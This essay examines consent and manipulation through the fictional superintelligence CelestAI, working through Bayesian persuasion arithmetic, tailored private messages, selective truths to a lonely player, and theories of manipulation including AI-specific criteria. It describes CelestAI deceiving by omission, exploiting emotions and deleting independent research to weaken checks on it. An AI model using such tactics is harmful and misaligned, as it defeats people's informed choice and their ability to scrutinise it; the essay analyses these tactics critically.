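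A different worry applies to healthy people under no pressure. In *Devil's Offers* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses *The Golden Age*, a novel by John C. Wright in which powerful AIs will supply almost any alteration to a person's mind and nobody may stop an adult who chooses badly. He argues that such offers can harm people who are free to refuse, because a single lapse in a very long life may be enough to ruin it. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers* reposted a summary whose examples include a cheap escape into eternal virtual reality, which is very nearly what CelestAI offers.

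Yudkowsky does not rule out people having dangerous powers, but he thinks it matters whether they acquire them by their own efforts, which takes time and some understanding, or receive them from something much cleverer before they are ready. One reader replied that skill at changing your own brain is a poor guarantee that you can repair a mistake. Another pointed out that Wright's characters can sign "Werewolf Contracts", which appoint someone to keep them away from harmful alterations, by force if necessary. A person could then use one moment of good sense to guard against many moments of weakness, although a third reader objected that people could cancel the contract.

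The mere existence of an offer can also make it harder to refuse. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1992 that a patient who has the option of euthanasia can no longer stay alive by default, because other people may ask her to justify living. Greg has a similar problem, since nobody expected a man to explain why he still had a body before uploading existed. CelestAI tells him that his parents, who have already uploaded, ask every day how much longer he will stay outside.

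## Checking what the person was told: selective truth and tailored arguments

CelestAI tells Greg that his parents ask about him every day. This may be true, but CelestAI chose to tell him, and he can't find out whether it prompts them to ask. CelestAI can put a lot of pressure on people this way without saying anything false. That is a problem for disclosure, just as it is when a surgeon tells no lies but doesn't mention an alternative to an operation.

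### What CelestAI may say

In the story, CelestAI says, "I can only say things that I believe to be true to Hofvarpnir employees." The rule protects Hanna and Lars, who work at Hofvarpnir, the studio that built CelestAI, but not ordinary players such as David. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI rarely lies outright to anyone, because lying would risk losing their trust. It prefers exact wording, omission and hiding the truth in plain sight.

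Fear of losing trust is weaker protection than a rule against lying, because fear only deters lies that someone might discover. People outside can hardly check what CelestAI says about life inside the computer, because CelestAI runs the computer.

Whenever CelestAI promises to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", it is stating a serious restriction that is easy to mistake for a slogan. A woman who values her work as a surgeon, for example, will get only as much of it as friendship and ponies allow. CelestAI tells her this every time, but it has to add the phrase so often that it becomes a running joke in the story. CelestAI also claims that its conduct is ethical even by human moral standards, without specifying whose. And people in the story speak of "emigrating" to Equestria, which suggests that the same person will arrive there, a claim that pessimists about uploading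 deny.

CelestAI is selective in what it tells David. Because he is lonely, it tells him that most of the attractive women at college chase a minority of "alpha bad boys" and that people have lied to him about what girls want. TV Tropes notes that the story doesn't settle whether this is true. Even if it is, it describes only college, and CelestAI could just as truthfully have told him that people leave college and meet other people.

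David also badly needs to know who he is courting. He has fallen for Butterscotch, a unicorn in the game whom he defended from a bully. CelestAI controls all the game's characters, though many players don't realise this at first, and Butterscotch gets a mind of her own only after David uploads. Until then, he is courting CelestAI. If nobody told him this, he gave up his body partly for someone who did not yet exist.

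### An honest test that wins over 60 people in 100

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far a persuader can get by controlling what the listener learns, without ever lying. The listener is "Bayesian", meaning she revises her probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants. In the main example, a prosecutor must report everything his investigation finds, but he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor only wants convictions, yet he can still get her to convict 60% of defendants.

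The same arithmetic applies to uploading. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 0.3 probability that uploading would be good for her, judged by what she cares about now. She will agree if that probability reaches 0.5. If CelestAI tells her nothing, she will refuse.

CelestAI offers Nora an evening in a trial version of Equestria that ends with a result of "go" or "stop". It has designed the trial so that everyone who would be better off uploading gets "go", and so do three-sevenths of the people who would be worse off. It tells her all this beforehand.

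Imagine 100 people in Nora's position. Uploading would be good for 30 of them, and they all get "go". Of the other 70, three-sevenths, or 30 people, also get "go", and the remaining 40 get "stop". So 60 people get "go", and uploading is good for half of them. In symbols,

P(good | go) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough for Nora to agree, and everyone else who gets "go" will agree too. With a perfectly accurate test, only 30 people would have agreed.

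CelestAI can't do better than 60 with any other test. Honest evidence makes some people more hopeful and others less so, but their probabilities must still average 0.3, as they did at the start. If a share *q* of the people end up at 0.5 or above, the average is at least 0.5*q*. So *q* can be at most 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

Nora gains nothing from this. Since she would agree at exactly 0.5, she must think a bad upload would harm her as much as a good one would benefit her. If a good upload scores +1, a bad one −1 and staying 0, then of the 100 people, 30 gain a point, 30 lose a point and 40 stay at 0. The total is zero, as it would have been if CelestAI had kept quiet. With an accurate test, 30 people would have gained a point and nobody would have lost one, an average gain of 0.3 across the 100.

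Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern when a firm designs a free trial. The best trial for the firm leaves some customers certain that the product is wrong for them and the rest only just willing to buy, so the firm takes all the benefit. They compare this to a car salesman who tells some buyers that a car won't suit them so that the others trust him. CelestAI's honesty towards the 40 people who get "stop" serves the same purpose, and it isn't evidence that CelestAI puts their interests first.

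If "go" meant "you will be better off", CelestAI would be lying to 30 people. But it can say that half of those with Nora's result are better off uploading, which is true even if it knows that Nora is in the other half. A human tester might have nothing better than the group figure, but CelestAI can predict individuals, so it probably knows which half she is in. Any reasonable patient would want to be told, and by that standard CelestAI has failed to disclose the most important fact it has.

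### A different message for each listener

CelestAI can also talk to everyone separately. In the comments on *Caelum Est Conterrens*, Chatoyance's story in the same setting, Iceman accepted as fair criticism that CelestAI sounds much the same with every character in *Friendship is Optimal*, when it would adapt to each of them.

A change to Nora's example shows what tailoring could add. Suppose there are equal numbers of bold, average and cautious people. They all think uploading has a 0.3 probability of being good, but bold people will agree to it if that probability reaches 0.4, average people at 0.5 and cautious people at 0.75. Suppose too that uploading is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, because it depends on something like whether life as a pony is still enjoyable after a thousand years.

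If CelestAI can make only one public announcement, it has to decide whom to aim at:

- It can raise the probability to 0.4 in 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, of cases. Only bold people then agree, so average agreement is a third of 75%, or 25%.
- It can raise it to 0.5 in 60% of cases. Bold and average people agree, so average agreement is two-thirds of 60%, or 40%.
- It can raise it to 0.75 in 40% of cases. Everyone agrees, so average agreement is 40%.

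Mixing these strategies doesn't help. Whatever probability *p* people end up with, the share who agree is never more than 4/3 of *p*. Since *p* must average 0.3, average agreement can't exceed 4/3 × 0.3, or 40%.

With private messages, CelestAI can bring each person just to the point of agreeing.

| Listener | Probability needed | Chance of "go" if uploading is bad | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
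| Bold | 0.4 | 9/14 | 75% |
| Average | 0.5 | 3/7 | 60% |
| Cautious | 0.75 | 1/7 | 40% |

Average agreement is now (75 + 60 + 40) / 3, or about 58%. All the extra agreement, compared with the announcement aimed at cautious people, is mistaken, because everyone agrees under both schemes when uploading is good, which is 30% of the time. Mistaken agreement rises from 10% of the time with the announcement to about 28% with the private messages.

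These figures depend on the thresholds, and only experiments can show how much personalised messages achieve in practice. They also depend on people not sharing their messages. CelestAI says "stop" only when uploading is bad, so a bold woman who got "go" would change her mind if her cautious neighbour told her he had got "stop". If everyone shared their messages, the effect would be the same as a public announcement, and CelestAI would be back to 40% at best.

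Kamenica and Gentzkow treat each listener separately only when each one cares only about their own choice. In a town that people are leaving, and in most families, people also care about what others choose. An article in the *American Economic Review* (2016) shows that when a group votes, a politician's honest evidence can leave every voter worse off.

Suppose three sisters have promised to upload together or stay together, whichever the majority prefers. They know that life as a pony would suit exactly one of them, who would gain as much as each of the others would lose. Each has a one in three chance of being that sister, so they would all vote to stay. CelestAI then truthfully names one sister whom it wouldn't suit. The other two now each have an even chance, which is just enough for them to vote yes. They outvote the third, who must still consent to her own upload but has promised to.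 There are always two sisters whom pony life wouldn't suit, so CelestAI can always name one and win the vote, even though each sister started with a two in three chance of losing by uploading.

### Perfect reasoners and real people

The example assumes that Nora reasons perfectly, knows how CelestAI designed the test, and can rely on CelestAI to run it and report the result. It also assumes that she and CelestAI start from the same estimate of 0.3, and that CelestAI can't change what happens to her if she refuses. Under these assumptions, honest information alone never makes a person worse off on average, since she could always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would gain the persuader more.

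So if people in the story started out as doubtful as Nora and reasoned as well as she does, CelestAI would win over at most 60% of them, but it wins over nearly everyone. Some may have been keen from the start. CelestAI can also make refusal worse, as it does when it lets a town empty. With no further information, uploading is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to Nora. If life outside gets worse by 0.4 on the same scale, she will agree without being told anything.

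The other explanation is that real people are easier to mislead. Suppose CelestAI changes the trial so that everyone gets "go", without telling Nora, who still assumes that only three-sevenths of unsuitable people do. All 100 people agree, and 30 gain while 70 lose, for an average result of −0.4. CelestAI need not say anything false, so long as nobody asks how the trial works. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason.

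Even people who know the design may draw the wrong conclusion from it. CelestAI could truthfully say that its test has never missed anyone who would be happy as a pony. Many people would take this to mean that anyone who passes will be happy, but half of those who get "go" will not be. The arithmetic does not account for this framing because it is for a perfect reasoner, who would not be affected by it.

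Nora also relies on CelestAI not to repeat the test until it gets the result it wants. If an unsuitable person has a 3/7 chance of getting "go" each time, her chance of at least one "go" in three independent attempts is 1 − (4/7)³, or about 81%. Such a "go" raises the probability that Nora is suitable only to about 0.35. She would refuse if she knew about the earlier attempts, so if CelestAI didn't tell her, she would agree to something that was probably bad for her.

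Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the major biomedical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients, which makes it harder to run several trials and publish only the best one. CelestAI asks again after every refusal, and nobody keeps a similar register of its attempts.

A second opinion would help too. Nora is exactly undecided after "go", so even a little more honest evidence is valuable to her. Suppose an old friend judges whether uploading would suit her and is right 80% of the time. If Nora follows the friend's advice after "go", she will upload half the time, with an 80% chance that it suits her, and otherwise stay. Her average result after "go" rises from 0 to 0.3. If CelestAI knew about the friend, it could adjust the test, but it would have to make "go" more informative to keep persuading her.

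Independent advice gets scarcer as the story goes on. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI hacks every website it can find that hosts Hanna's research, deletes the copies, and persuades as many programmers who understand the research as possible to upload. It does this to stop anyone building a hostile AI, which may be a good enough reason. But those programmers were the people best able to check what CelestAI said about itself.

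### Treating silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached a result that is much more encouraging for listeners. In their models a seller knows the quality of his goods and can keep quiet about it but can't lie. If buyers know that he has this information and can verify whatever he shows them, they can take his silence as a sign of poor quality.

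Suppose CelestAI has a file on each person that rates, from 1 to 5, how well uploading would suit them. All five ratings are equally common. CelestAI can open the file or keep it shut, but can't alter it, and it wants people to think their rating is high. If it kept every file shut, people would assume an average rating of 3, so it does better by opening the files of those with a 4 or 5. A shut file then means a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so CelestAI should open the 3s as well. Now a shut file means a 1 or a 2, so it should also open the 2s. Only the 1s stay shut, and anyone whose file is shut can infer that their rating is 1.

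Nora can use the same reasoning. She tells CelestAI that she will refuse unless it proves that uploading would be good for her, and that she will take anything less than proof to mean no. If CelestAI knows the answer and can prove it, 30 people in 100 will now agree instead of 60, and nobody will agree by mistake.

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. But a prosecutor who chooses not to order a test has no result to disclose, and the judge can't treat his silence as proof that the test would have gone badly. Nora's tactic therefore works only if CelestAI can't plausibly plead ignorance. A village doctor often doesn't know whether a patient will regret an operation, but CelestAI predicts people well enough to choose the conversation that will persuade them, so Nora is entitled to be suspicious when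 it says it doesn't know whether she would be happy.

Hofvarpnir's staff can use this tactic because CelestAI is not allowed to lie to them. Lars could have asked whether anything in the upload centre would make him more likely to agree. If CelestAI was about to inject him with alcohol, it could not have answered no. It might have replied, truthfully, that the beer was virtual, and Lars would have had to notice that this didn't answer his question. David's task is harder because CelestAI may lie to him, so he can trust only what he can check.

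Sceptical listeners still have to think of the right question. When CelestAI converts the Earth, it kills all the planet's non-human life. A woman who has spent her life protecting sea birds would surely want to know if it planned to do this, but she might not think to ask when she is talking to a pony.

People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. In experiments published in 2021 by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. The first player often hid low numbers, and the second tended to guess too high when told nothing. If people make this mistake in a simple game, they will probably also make it when a charming persuader leaves out facts about a choice that will affect the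 rest of their lives.

### What disclosure would require

If CelestAI told Nora everything it knows about uploading, it would bury the important facts among the trivial ones. In her example, two facts matter to the decision: whether CelestAI changed the trial, and what it predicts for her in particular. If CelestAI had changed the trial so that everyone got "go", telling her so would raise her average result from −0.4 to 0, because she would know that "go" meant nothing and stay at home. But she also averages 0 when she knows all about the original trial. To do better, she needs to know CelestAI's prediction for her, which would raise the average to 0.3.

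Because CelestAI can make such a prediction, it has more to disclose than an ordinary surgeon, who can't make one and so can't be blamed for not sharing it. CelestAI should tell Nora whether it expects uploading to be good for her by her present standards, how sure it is, and whether it would say the same things to someone it expected to regret uploading.

CelestAI should also tell Nora the best reasons to refuse. A persuader that can pick out the truth most likely to win her over can just as easily pick out the one most likely to put her off, so it can't plead ignorance or lack of time if it mentions only the first. But the most off-putting truth may not be very important. A graphic account of what uploading does to the brain, like a graphic account of surgery, might frighten a dying woman out of a decision she had good reason to make. CelestAI should choose facts by how much they bear on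 what Nora cares about, whichever way they push her. Even then, it could present a complete and balanced set of facts in a way that bypasses her reasoning.

A true prediction can also mislead. Lars has an unpleasant first month as a pony, then learns that CelestAI can change his brain so that he enjoys it, and asks for the change. Before he uploaded, CelestAI could have truthfully told him that he would come to love being a pony. That would have misled him unless CelestAI also told him about the unpleasant month and the change to his brain.

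## Telling persuasion from manipulation

In February 2014 two readers of *Friendship is Optimal* argued on LessWrong about Lars, who spends most of his time after uploading getting drunk and having sex. One reader thought a life spent satisfying instincts was barely human and CelestAI should have led him to want something better. The other defended Lars's right to stay as he was. They were soon arguing about how one mind may change another, which matters just as much when someone is deciding whether to upload.

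### Arguments and tunes

Lars's defender doubted that any true fact could legitimately lead Lars to new preferences. The critic thought the preferences were already there, because everyone has within them most of what anyone has ever wanted, and the right conditions will bring it out. The defender offered Gandhi as a counterexample, saying that a pill might turn him into a murderer, but a pill isn't a fact, or even an argument. The critic answered that no pill would be needed, since a patient manipulator could teach anyone who had ever fantasised about killing to enjoy it.

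The defender accepted that this was possible but not that it was allowed. Someone who wants to talk the defender into murder may mention unknown facts, point out other preferences that conflict with the one against murder, or try new moral arguments. They may not hum a tune that exploits a quirk of the brain to overwrite the preference. The defender said that only the arguments have "cognitive legitimacy". Arguments address someone with beliefs and aims, who can accept the person they become through the conversation as still themselves, whereas the tune replaces them with someone else.

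The defender conceded that the distinction between persuasion and manipulation is moral rather than natural. It exists because people have preferences about how others may change them, but a persuader can't escape blame by overwriting those preferences first.

By this standard, Lars's virtual beer was manipulation, because alcohol weakens a man's objections without answering them. The defender was inclined to forgive much of what CelestAI did to people before they uploaded, on the grounds that getting everyone into the computer mattered more than how it was done. That might justify what CelestAI did to Lars, but it wouldn't make his yes count as consent. Similarly, a firefighter may be right to drag a man out of a burning house against his will.

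### One step at a time

The critic replied by comparing persuasion to a word ladder, a puzzle in which the player changes one word into another a letter at a time. "Cold" becomes "cord", then "card", "ward" and "warm". Every step is a real word, so requiring real words doesn't stop the player from getting from "cold" to "warm". In the same way, the critic argued, a sufficiently clever mind could change a person's preferences one by one, with each change following sensibly from the last. Insisting on consistency wouldn't help, because nobody is fully consistent and the persuader could exploit any inconsistency.

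The critic concluded that people can't forbid a cleverer mind to "hack" them, because they don't know how to define hacking precisely enough, and the cleverer mind would reach the same end by some method the definition allowed. The critic also concluded that if the end is the same, it is irrational to care which method was used.

Economists have a standard example of how inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose Lars prefers a sports car to a motorbike, a yacht to a sports car, and a motorbike to a yacht, and will pay $1,000 to exchange any of them for the one he prefers. He starts with the motorbike. A dealer trades him the car, then the yacht, then the motorbike again. Lars now has what he started with and is $3,000 poorer, although the dealer told no lies and Lars preferred what he was getting every time. Lars would have refused if the dealer had proposed all three exchanges as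 a package, so a person can accept each step in a series that he would reject as a whole.

A chain of arguments can also fail in more ordinary ways. Every step in a mathematical proof preserves truth, so a thousand steps are as safe as one, but the steps in an everyday argument are less certain. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole chain has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being sound. A listener can therefore be right to accept each step but still doubt the conclusion.

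The persuader may also choose where someone's reasoning leads. Suppose Nora believes both that she should never leave her elderly father and that she is entitled to a life of her own. CelestAI may fairly point out that these beliefs conflict, since the defender's list of permitted methods includes this, but that doesn't settle which belief should give way. If Nora is torn, the one she keeps may depend on which one CelestAI describes last. With ten such conflicts there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to settle them all. CelestAI can predict which order of conversation leads to each and pick one that ends in uploading, so it would have chosen the conclusion even though Nora did all the reasoning herself.

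Persuasion isn't suspicious just because it takes a long time, though. A man who grew up despising his neighbours' religion may lose the prejudice over twenty years of friendships and reading, and end up with views that would have disgusted him at eighteen. Lars's defender claimed to avoid any activity likely to cause a dramatic reversal of preferences, but that policy would have kept this man a bigot. Nobody manipulated him, since his friends weren't choosing each remark to lead him to a particular view, and he could have reached the same views by many other routes.

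That suggests a better test than the defender's list. Someone who hopes Nora will stay could present the same arguments to her in a different order. If she still wants to upload, it is probably because of the arguments themselves. If her answer changes with the order, CelestAI has mostly been choosing for her.

So the critic was right that legitimate steps can lead almost anywhere, but wrong that this leaves no reason to prefer them. A tune can install a false belief as easily as a true one, whereas a listener may check an argument and find that it is false. A long series of conversations also gives people time to think it over or ask a friend. These protections are weaker against CelestAI than against a human persuader, which is a reason to be warier of its arguments but hardly a reason to accept its use of tunes.

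The critic's point about definitions is a serious problem for Hanna, because CelestAI obeys exact wording. It is less serious for anyone judging afterwards whether Lars consented, because there can be a real difference between persuading and hacking even if no programmer can write it down. Laws against fraud don't list every possible trick, yet juries recognise new ones, because they can ask what the law is for and are about as clever as the fraudsters.

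### David's loneliness

The two readers also disagreed about CelestAI's ordinary conversation. The defender thought it changed only people's plans, through CelestAI's choice of what to tell them. The critic thought that how CelestAI told the story and what it left out could change their preferences too. David is a good test case because CelestAI seems to have influenced him using only words.

TV Tropes quotes the theory of dating that CelestAI used on David, in which the top 70% of attractive women are after the top 30% of "alpha bad boys". CelestAI tells him that people have lied to him about what girls want, and that "this depresses you since you've only recently worked that out". Even if the figures were right, they wouldn't justify despair. In a college with 100 women and 100 men, 70 women would be chasing 30 men, and if each of those men settled down with one woman, the other 40 women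 would be left to look elsewhere, which CelestAI doesn't mention. CelestAI also explains David's sadness to him and credits him with discovering the cause, so he can't easily doubt the theory without doubting himself.

David can think about whether this is true, which he couldn't do with a tune, but it doesn't look like a fair argument either. The philosopher Robert Noggle begins *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) by describing manipulation as a way of getting someone to do what they weren't initially inclined to do. That also covers honest persuasion, so the difficulty is to say what else manipulation involves.

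The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that a persuader might use when reasons have failed to move someone. They include charming the other person, nagging, exaggerating, and making them doubt their own judgement. The persuader could also make them feel bad about themselves and present the choice the persuader wants as a relief, which is close to what CelestAI does to David. Most theories of what these tactics have in common explain manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

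If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising does, then none of Irving's tactics qualifies. Nor does the pitch to David, who has to understand the theory and draw a conclusion from it. Yet many swindles depend on the victim reasoning well. A man who forges a surveyor's report wants the buyer to read it carefully and infer that the roof is sound. The game's scoring system comes closer to bypassing reason. When David stands up for Butterscotch, his character's kindness score rises by two, though nobody knows what the points measure. According to TV Tropes, the scores and badges steer players by appealing to the part of the mind that likes seeing numbers go up.

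A less demanding definition, proposed by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum in 2019, treats manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. David can see some of CelestAI's influence on him. It openly tries to talk players into uploading, and when people press it about its friendliness, it admits to having a purpose but insists that the friendship is real. But David can't see why it chose to talk about dating that day, or why it chose those words.

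Nobody can see all the reasons behind anything CelestAI says. In Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens*, it tells the heroine, Síofra, to go to bed. This may be good advice, and it may also make CelestAI seem more trustworthy than a game designed to keep her playing all night. She can't tell how much that influenced CelestAI's choice. If hidden reasons are enough for manipulation, then CelestAI manipulates people whenever it speaks, even when it truthfully tells a patient that uploading will destroy her body. Defining manipulation by hidden reasons also leaves out obvious tactics such as nagging and guilt trips. Some philosophers reply that only the intention has to be hidden, but a nag's intention is usually obvious too.

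Noggle's own theory, from 1996, is that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that, by the manipulator's own standards, that person shouldn't. Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous, knowing that Desdemona is faithful. The theory covers open as well as hidden influence, because a guilt trip is a trick if the person laying it on thinks the guilt is undeserved.

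It also explains what was wrong with Ruth's visit to her neighbour on the anniversary of his wife's death. She chose that day because she knew grief would make the house seem emptier than it would a week later. A friend who waits for a calm evening also chooses his moment, but it is one when the old man will see his situation more accurately.

Whether CelestAI tricked David depends on what it expected to happen to him. If it foresaw that he would meet someone within a few years, it encouraged despair that it knew was mistaken. If it foresaw a lifetime of loneliness, it was closer to a doctor giving bad news, although it also blamed "alpha bad boys", which a doctor would not normally do. TV Tropes doesn't state what CelestAI expected, but it describes the pitch as preying on David's lack of success.

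*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery theory the most influential account of manipulation and credits it with avoiding the counterexamples that defeated its rivals, but argues that it fails too. One problem is that a manipulator may have no view about what the victim ought to feel. The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulators are careless, in the sense that they choose a method because it works, not because it will show people what reasons they have. A machine that plans every sentence can still be careless in this sense. With David, CelestAI had no need to care whether the theory of dating was true so long as he found it convincing.

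Klenk's proposal may be too strict, since even CelestAI's honest explanation to a dying woman would count as manipulation if CelestAI chose honesty only because it would work on her. She would have received all the reasons she needed, and it seems harsh to call her consent invalid because of CelestAI's motive for giving them. That motive matters a great deal when we judge CelestAI's character, but what CelestAI told her matters more when we judge her consent.

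Pressure explains less of what happened to David. CelestAI didn't make him lonely, and it attached no penalty to staying in its remarks about dating. But he had fallen for Butterscotch, whom CelestAI controlled, and it could have made her sigh each time he logged off. TV Tropes doesn't say that it did. Those sighs would have been the same kind of pressure as Irving's threat to sulk, and more effective because David would have thought they were hers.

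No single theory covers everything on Irving's list, and some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a definition at all. We can still judge David's consent. CelestAI gave him a slanted picture of his prospects and used it to deepen a sadness that made him easier to persuade, which is enough to put his consent in doubt under most of these theories.

CelestAI didn't have to avoid mentioning David's loneliness, which was one of his best reasons to upload. It could have told him that his shard would have about twenty mares for every stallion, that it would design most of the ponies there to suit him, and that Butterscotch would not have a mind of her own until he arrived. It could also have told him how likely he was to find someone if he stayed. He might well have agreed to upload, still thinking about his loneliness but with a fair idea of what he could do about it.

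### Criteria for AI systems

Philosophers mostly wrote these theories about people, whose motives are at least familiar. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria that researchers could apply to machines, including machines whose designers, like Hanna, never meant them to manipulate anyone. The criteria are incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

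A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. For CelestAI the path is easy to trace:

what CelestAI says → what David believes about his prospects → whether he uploads → how fully CelestAI can satisfy his values.

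A system may have an incentive to manipulate but be too weak or too poorly trained to act on it. The incentive also grows with the system's power and the time it has. Carroll and colleagues note that a video site can't get someone addicted with one recommendation but might with many. Similarly, CelestAI could spend weeks on David's friendship with Butterscotch before mentioning his body.

Intent is the second criterion. Carroll and colleagues want to separate manipulation that happens by chance from manipulation that follows a pattern, without claiming that machines have minds. They count a system as intending an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. One test they discuss, which the computer scientist Hal Ashton adapted from criminal law, requires that the system had an alternative, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause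 it, and benefited from it. CelestAI meets all four conditions. It could have talked to David about something else, it can see whether he uploads, it predicted that he would, and it counts his upload as a gain.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is harder to define. On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it, so researchers have to estimate how the person would have changed without the system's influence.

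The table applies the four criteria to the pitch to David and to an honest conversation with a dying woman who has asked about uploading.

| Criterion | David | The dying woman |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, because CelestAI wants him to upload | Yes, for the same reason |
| Intent | Yes, because it planned the effect | Yes, for the same reason |
| Covertness | High, because he doesn't know why it brought up dating | Lower, because she chose the questions |
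| Harm | Disputed, because he gives up a long life outside for a happier one inside | Small, because she had only weeks to live |

Incentive and intent are useful tests for investigating a video site, where nobody knows whether the software is planning anything. CelestAI always has a motive and a plan, so these tests can't separate persuasion from manipulation in its conversations, and the distinction has to depend on covertness and harm.

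It would be a mistake to make harm the test of manipulation here. If life as a pony is good, David may be better off, and the test would clear CelestAI of manipulating him. That would bring back the reliance on a machine's judgement that Hanna's consent rule was meant to avoid. Carroll and colleagues mention the opposite view, that even beneficial manipulation does harm by overriding a person's own deliberation. The European Union's AI Act requires a more ordinary kind of harm. It bans purposefully manipulative techniques only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and David would presumably say that CelestAI had done him none.

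*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, because more covertness tends to mean more manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire. Covertness is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed a system influencing them, but people may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

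*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation more narrowly, as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the system hides from them. This definition covers a chatbot that recommends a brand of vitamins without revealing that the manufacturer has paid for the recommendation. It would largely exclude CelestAI, which constantly announces its objective. But people can know a persuader's objective and still not see how it is achieving it.

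The same paper uses changes in people's beliefs to test whether a warning display can counteract a manipulative chatbot. That makes sense in an experiment where the researchers gave the chatbot its hidden aim. Outside the laboratory, a change in belief shows only that someone was influenced, not that they were manipulated, since a good geography lesson also changes beliefs.

### Doctors, teachers and advertisers

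CelestAI's defenders can reply that everyone who knows more than their listener does some of this. Doctors decide how to describe an operation, teachers decide which example comes first, and advertisers decide which of a customer's wishes to appeal to. We still count a patient's consent when her surgeon is good at explaining things. If CelestAI only does the same with more skill, it differs from these people only in degree, and we should either accept its persuasion or become much more suspicious of our own.

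Knowing more than the listener is not in itself a fault in a persuader. Patients go to surgeons because surgeons know more, and CelestAI's knowledge of uploading is likewise a reason to listen to it.

Some influence is unavoidable. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they are told it has a 90% survival rate than when they are told it has a 10% death rate, and a surgeon who gives both figures has to say one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the case of a man on a crowded underground train who can't help bumping into people. On his way to a job interview, he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. The crowd excuses his accidental bumps, but not that one. A scrupulous surgeon can give both figures and toss a coin to decide which comes first. CelestAI could do the same, but would presumably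 do so only if it expected the order to make no difference to the person's decision.

Differences of degree can also matter a great deal, as between a warm bath and a scalding one. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. In 1997 the philosopher Michael Phillips replied with a large body of evidence that critics greatly overestimate what advertising can do. That is a fair defence of advertisers, but it doesn't apply to CelestAI because she is a superintelligent persuader.

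Teachers and CelestAI have different aims. A good maths teacher's advantage over her pupils shrinks over the school year because her lessons help them catch her mistakes, and she may be delighted when one of them does. CelestAI doesn't teach David to see through its arguments, and if he refutes one and stays out of the computer as a result, it counts that as a loss. According to TV Tropes, it often lets people think they are winning an argument when they are doing what it wants.

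Advertisers are the closest human comparison, because they also want a particular answer and may not care much how they get it. But someone who falls for an advertisement for orange squash loses only the price of a bottle, and European law gives people 14 days to return most things they buy online. We can reasonably tolerate more manipulation in small, reversible choices than in large, permanent ones. A trick that would not invalidate the sale of a shirt may invalidate consent to give up one's body. The defenders' argument counts against them here, since we would not accept a surgeon who recruited patients with an advertiser's methods.

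In 2005 the business ethicist Alan Strudler suggested a more direct way to tell a surgeon's influence from a swindler's. He wrote that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person doesn't know how it works. A surgeon can say that she mentioned the survival rate first because she thinks the operation is a good idea, and most patients will still be able to decide. Ruth's neighbour would probably ask her to leave if he learned why she had visited on the anniversary, but he would probably be touched to learn why his friend had waited for a calm evening. Strudler didn't offer this as a complete definition, and it doesn't cover nagging, which works on people who know exactly what is happening.

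CelestAI could try to pass this test by confessing. It might predict that David would find frankness charming, and so tell him that it had brought up dating because he was lonely. That would carry as little risk as Allocator's confession to Charlie. So the information ought to come from someone else, in words that CelestAI didn't choose.

Suppose David's friend James, who doubts at the start that the game will be any good, tells him that CelestAI has been speaking for Butterscotch all along, and that it talks about dating because that is where David is easiest to influence. David is embarrassed and takes a few days to think. If he then decides that he would rather have company designed for him than go on as he is, CelestAI's case persuades him even without its tricks. If he is only angry, its case was weak from the start.

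## Weighing what a yes proves when the persuader rarely fails

Steven_Bukal thought that people would leave any talk with a superintelligence in the state of mind it wanted, and suggested that Iceman emphasize this by having CelestAI adapt more to each listener and perhaps tell different people contradictory things to get them to upload.

Suppose CelestAI told James that uploaded people hardly ever change and David that everyone changes within a month, and both agreed to upload. It must have misled at least one of them. And if CelestAI can find an argument to win over anyone, someone who hears only that both men agreed learns little about whether uploading suits either of them.

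### How much a yes proves

Nora agrees to upload, and her brother wants to know whether uploading will be good for her by her own values. Before he hears her answer, he thinks the chances are even. After he hears it, his estimate should depend on who she was talking to.

Suppose first that the persuader was a sensible doctor with nothing to gain. The doctor's patients say yes 80% of the time when uploading would be good for them and 20% of the time when it would be bad. With 100 patients of each kind, 100 would say yes in total, and uploading would be good for 80 of them. Nora's yes would therefore let her brother be 80% confident that uploading is good for her.

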